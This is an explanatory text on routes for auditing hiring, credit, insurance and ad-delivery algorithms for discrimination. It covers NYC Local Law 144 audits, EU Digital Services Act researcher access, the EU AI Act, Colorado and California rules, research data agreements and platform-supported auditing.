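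An explanation like that is close to a single query in a probing audit. A refused applicant at the lender with two neighbourhoods might learn that another address would have got them the loan. But the company runs the query and chooses which change to report. If the lender also uses income, it could tell the applicant that earning more would have helped and leave out the address.

Auditors can pool many people's requests for their own files. In 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked people to request their files from Schufa, Germany's main credit bureau, and donate copies. More than 2,000 did. But people with a grievance may be more likely to take part. Suppose everyone who applied to the lender can donate their file, and refused applicants are three times as likely to do so as approved ones. Then 90 refused members of group A would donate for every 70 approved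 ones, and 210 refused members of group B would donate for every 30 approved ones.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 0.43 |
| Donated files | 44% | 12.5% | 31 points | 0.29 |

The donated files make the gap look smaller and the impact ratio look worse. They are better for finding strange individual scores than for measuring disparities.

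### New York City's compulsory audits

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires yearly audits. Employers must post a summary of the results, but the law does not require them to act on those results. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools mainly calls for log audits. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the auditor must use "historical data", meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. The auditor may pool records from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed records or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead,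 but the city does not define significance or set a standard for test data. The city also bans the use of inferred group labels.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for audit results. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, while the data source was unclear in the rest.

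Some of these audits could have probed the tool if the auditor had submitted a realistic set of test applications and compared the outputs. Instead, at least one auditor made up the scores with a random number generator, so they give no information about the tool. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits of historical data, and often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical figures. This matters because combining data can hide gaps at particular positions, as happened when researchers combined all the applications in the pymetrics records.

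The required measure can also use a different cut-off from the employer's. For tools that give a score, auditors report the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each scores above the median, so the published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, and that includes 15% of group A but 5% of group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

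Many applicants had not stated their race or sex. In 83% of the audits this information was missing for at least some people, and in several it was missing for far more people than had given it. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits for each group:

lowest possible rate = selected / (applicants + people with missing data)

highest possible rate = (selected + people with missing data) / (applicants + people with missing data)

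Suppose a tool selects 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the highest selection rate among the other groups is also 50%. The group's impact ratio is 1. If another 50 applicants did not state their group, and all of them belonged to this one and were rejected, the group's actual selection rate would be 33% and its impact ratio 0.67.

If all the applicants with missing demographic data came from one group and the tool rejected them all, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that these applicants are unlikely all to come from one group. If they split them in the same proportions as the applicants who answered, the share falls to 28%. That is still a pessimistic limit, because it assumes that the tool rejected all the missing members of the group in question. In the reported figures, 53% of the audits already contained at least one ratio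 below 0.8, though some of those ratios would be chance results in small groups.

Few employers seem to have published anything, but outsiders can't assume that the rest broke the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their own tool falls under the law, so a website with no audit may belong to a company that broke the law, decided the law did not apply, or does not use such a tool.

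The city has had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Officials had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit (Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17. DCI Consulting, which itself carries out the audits employers must post, says the city has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

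For an outside auditor, Local Law 144 therefore provides some group totals but no records and no query access.

### Researchers' access to large platforms in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further, but only for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can demand data and explanations of how the algorithms work. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. "Vetted" researchers can also get internal data to study systemic risks, including harm to the right to non-discrimination.

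Researchers who want internal data apply to a national regulator. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, need the data they ask for and can keep it secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can propose an alternative if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025.

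The first results mostly concern public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly because the company's terms banned eligible researchers from scraping public data. AlgorithmWatch was in a much weaker position in 2021, when a platform could treat its own terms as final.

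The data may still be less detailed than researchers want. Zaccour and colleagues note that platforms should anonymise or pseudonymise personal data unless that would make the research impossible, and their simulations showed how much doing so can distort comparisons between groups. Article 40 also doesn't help an auditor of a bank or an ordinary employer. It could help an auditor who wants to know who is shown a job advertisement on LinkedIn, which is large enough to be covered.

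### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they screen job applicants, score people's creditworthiness, price life or health insurance, or decide who gets public benefits. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act gives most of the access to regulators. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can get a provider's documentation and its training and test data, including through a remote connection. They can also demand source code if they need it to check compliance and testing and documents have proved insufficient. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask for the documentation too. If the documentation doesn't show whether the law was broken, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. An equality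 body in the Dutch institute's position could then get more than group totals, and perhaps answers to queries it chose.

EU data protection law makes log audits harder by restricting the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, if strictly necessary and if synthetic or anonymised data would not do. But they must not give anyone else access to it, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The provision therefore helps companies test their own systems but does not help outsiders check the results. An auditor could still ask the company for totals by group, or arrange for a statistics office to match the records, as happened with Dutch student grants.

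These rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Auditors may therefore have to wait until the end of 2027 before regulators can use the Act fully against a hiring or credit model. The Commission also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data beyond high-risk systems.

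The AI Act gives journalists and academics no general right to data. They can look for problems in other ways and report what they find to an authority with the power to investigate.

### Colorado's rules for insurers

Colorado requires insurers to test their own models. A 2021 law bans unfair discrimination through insurers' use of outside data and predictive models, such as scores built from people's purchases. A regulation requires insurers to document how they govern and test these models and to report to the state regulator. It has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the regulator extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025.

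In September 2023 the regulator also published a draft rule on how life insurers should test for racial differences in outcomes. Insurers would estimate applicants' race with a version of BISG that adds first names, then compare approval rates and premiums between racial groups. If approval rates differed by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would have to test which outside data contributed to the difference.

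New York City bans the inferred group labels that Colorado's draft would require, so an auditor there has to leave out everyone who did not state their race. In Colorado, the estimated gap between racial groups would depend on the assumptions behind BISG, which estimates race from surname and address. Colorado's draft is probably more practical for insurers, which rarely know applicants' race. But the results would go to the regulator, so an outside auditor would need the regulator or a court to release them.

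### California's record-keeping and audit rules

California's employment rules, in force since 1 October 2025, could make log audits much easier. Employers must keep records for four years instead of two. These records include all applications and "automated-decision system data", according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). That term covers the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to develop or customise it for that employer. An expert with these records and query access could replay several years of applications.

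The rules make it much more likely that these records still exist when the California Civil Rights Department or a claimant asks for them, though they do not open the records to the public. An employer can also cite its own bias testing in its defence, and the quality and recency of the tests count, as does what the employer did about the results. According to Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues in *California approves landmark AI employment regulations*, the final rules dropped a requirement that companies selling these systems also keep records. This leaves a gap, because the seller may be the only one with records from many employers.

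The California Privacy Protection Agency has also given consumers the right to get information about automated decisions that affect them and to opt out of such decisions. Businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027.

In 2026 California added SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. It stops employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a worker can also request the last 12 months of their own data that the system mainly used for such a decision. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The right to data won't help rejected job applicants, but a union could collect its members' data and carry out a small log audit.

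Two other new Californian laws concern the auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out "covered" audits from that date. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a covered audit checks the systems, processes and internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to California creating a separate regime before national and international standards had settled, while OpenAI supported both bills. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

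These two laws may improve the audits that companies commission. Under that definition, a journalist who tests a hiring website on their own initiative would not need to register, but would not gain access either.

### Research agreements

The largest log audit of a hiring vendor came from a contract. Bommasani and colleagues published their agreement with pymetrics, which is useful to anyone negotiating something similar:

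- The company supplied anonymised applicant IDs, scores, occupation codes and the race and sex that applicants had stated.
- The researchers had to send the company any paper 30 days before publication. It could remove confidential information but could not change or block the findings.
- If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problem during those 30 days and have its efforts mentioned in the paper.
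- Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The right to publish would survive.
- The researchers could use the data only for the agreed project and could not pass it on. Access ended on 31 December 2025, and they had to delete the data within 24 hours of the end of the term.

The protection for publication is strong, because pymetrics could have cut off the data but not suppressed results the researchers already had. The main weakness is the duty to delete the data. The paper appeared in June 2026, after access had ended, so a sceptic could not get the records from the researchers to check the results. ProPublica, by contrast, published its COMPAS data, which let others find its error in counting reoffenders.

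A company can also decline to sign. Bommasani and colleagues know of no practical way to get data from other vendors, and they worry that their findings will discourage companies from sharing data or recording applicants' race. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access modelled on the Digital Services Act, and that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' central records. Large US employers already file reports on their staff, but these contain only totals, so nobody can use them to follow an applicant from one employer to another.

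### Letting the platform run the queries

Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann have proposed an arrangement that gives an auditor less data but more control. In an earlier study, from 2021, they used tools that any advertiser can buy to test how social media platforms deliver job advertisements. They placed pairs of advertisements for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, who are mostly men, and at Instacart, who are more often women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a larger share of men, while LinkedIn showed no such skew. Differences in qualifications could not explain Facebook's result, because the jobs had similar requirements.

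Someone outside the platform sees only who received each advertisement, which also depends on who was online and how much other advertisers bid. In what the three researchers call platform-supported auditing, the auditor gets closer to the algorithm:

1. The auditor chooses the advertisements or posts to test and the mix of users to test them on.
2. The platform calculates how relevant its algorithm considers each item to each user.
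3. It adds up the scores by group, adds random noise for privacy, and returns only the totals.
4. The auditor compares the groups.

The auditor never sees an individual user's data, and the platform does not have to reveal its code. Zaccour and colleagues report that the noise does not greatly reduce the auditor's statistical confidence if the audience is larger and the groups are equally represented.

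This is a probing audit with realistic people, which is hard to get any other way. A hiring vendor could do the same by scoring an auditor's invented résumés, or by running stored applications through a model and returning totals by race. The auditor would have to trust that the scores came from the real system, so they would still need a second source, such as data on who was actually shown the advertisements. The method also measures only the scores, not what the platform finally shows people.

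### Routes, data and methods

| Route | Data obtained | Method it permits | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | A website's answers to invented users | Probing audit | Does changing a name or address change the answer? |
| Scraping or volunteers | What the site shows the public or its users | Limited log audit | Do different users see different results? |
| Public records request | Totals, individual records or, occasionally, the model | Usually a log audit; probing if the agency releases the model | How did the agency treat each group? |
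| Lawsuit | Potentially logs, documents and the model | Log audit, probing or replay | Did a particular practice cause the disparity? |
| Requests for one's own data | One person's data and an explanation | A single comparison, or a log audit of volunteers | What affected this person's decision? |
| Local Law 144 | Published group totals, often pooled | Checking someone else's log audit | Did the tool's overall selection rates differ? |
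| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Public data and, for vetted researchers, internal data | Mostly log audits of very large platforms | Does the platform treat groups of users differently? |
| EU AI Act, for authorities | Documentation, datasets and sometimes source code | Log audit, probing or replay | Does a high-risk system comply with the law? |
| Colorado's insurance rules, for the regulator | Insurers' reports on their own testing | Checking an insurer's log audit | Do an insurer's decisions differ by estimated race? |
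| California's employment records, through an agency or court | Four years of applications and system data | Log audit, or replay if the model is available | How did an employer's system treat its applicants? |
| Research agreement | Whatever the contract lists | Log audit, and replay if the company helps | How did a vendor's system treat applicants across many employers? |
| Platform-supported auditing | Noisy group totals for items the auditor chose | Probing audit with real users | Does the algorithm itself favour one group? |
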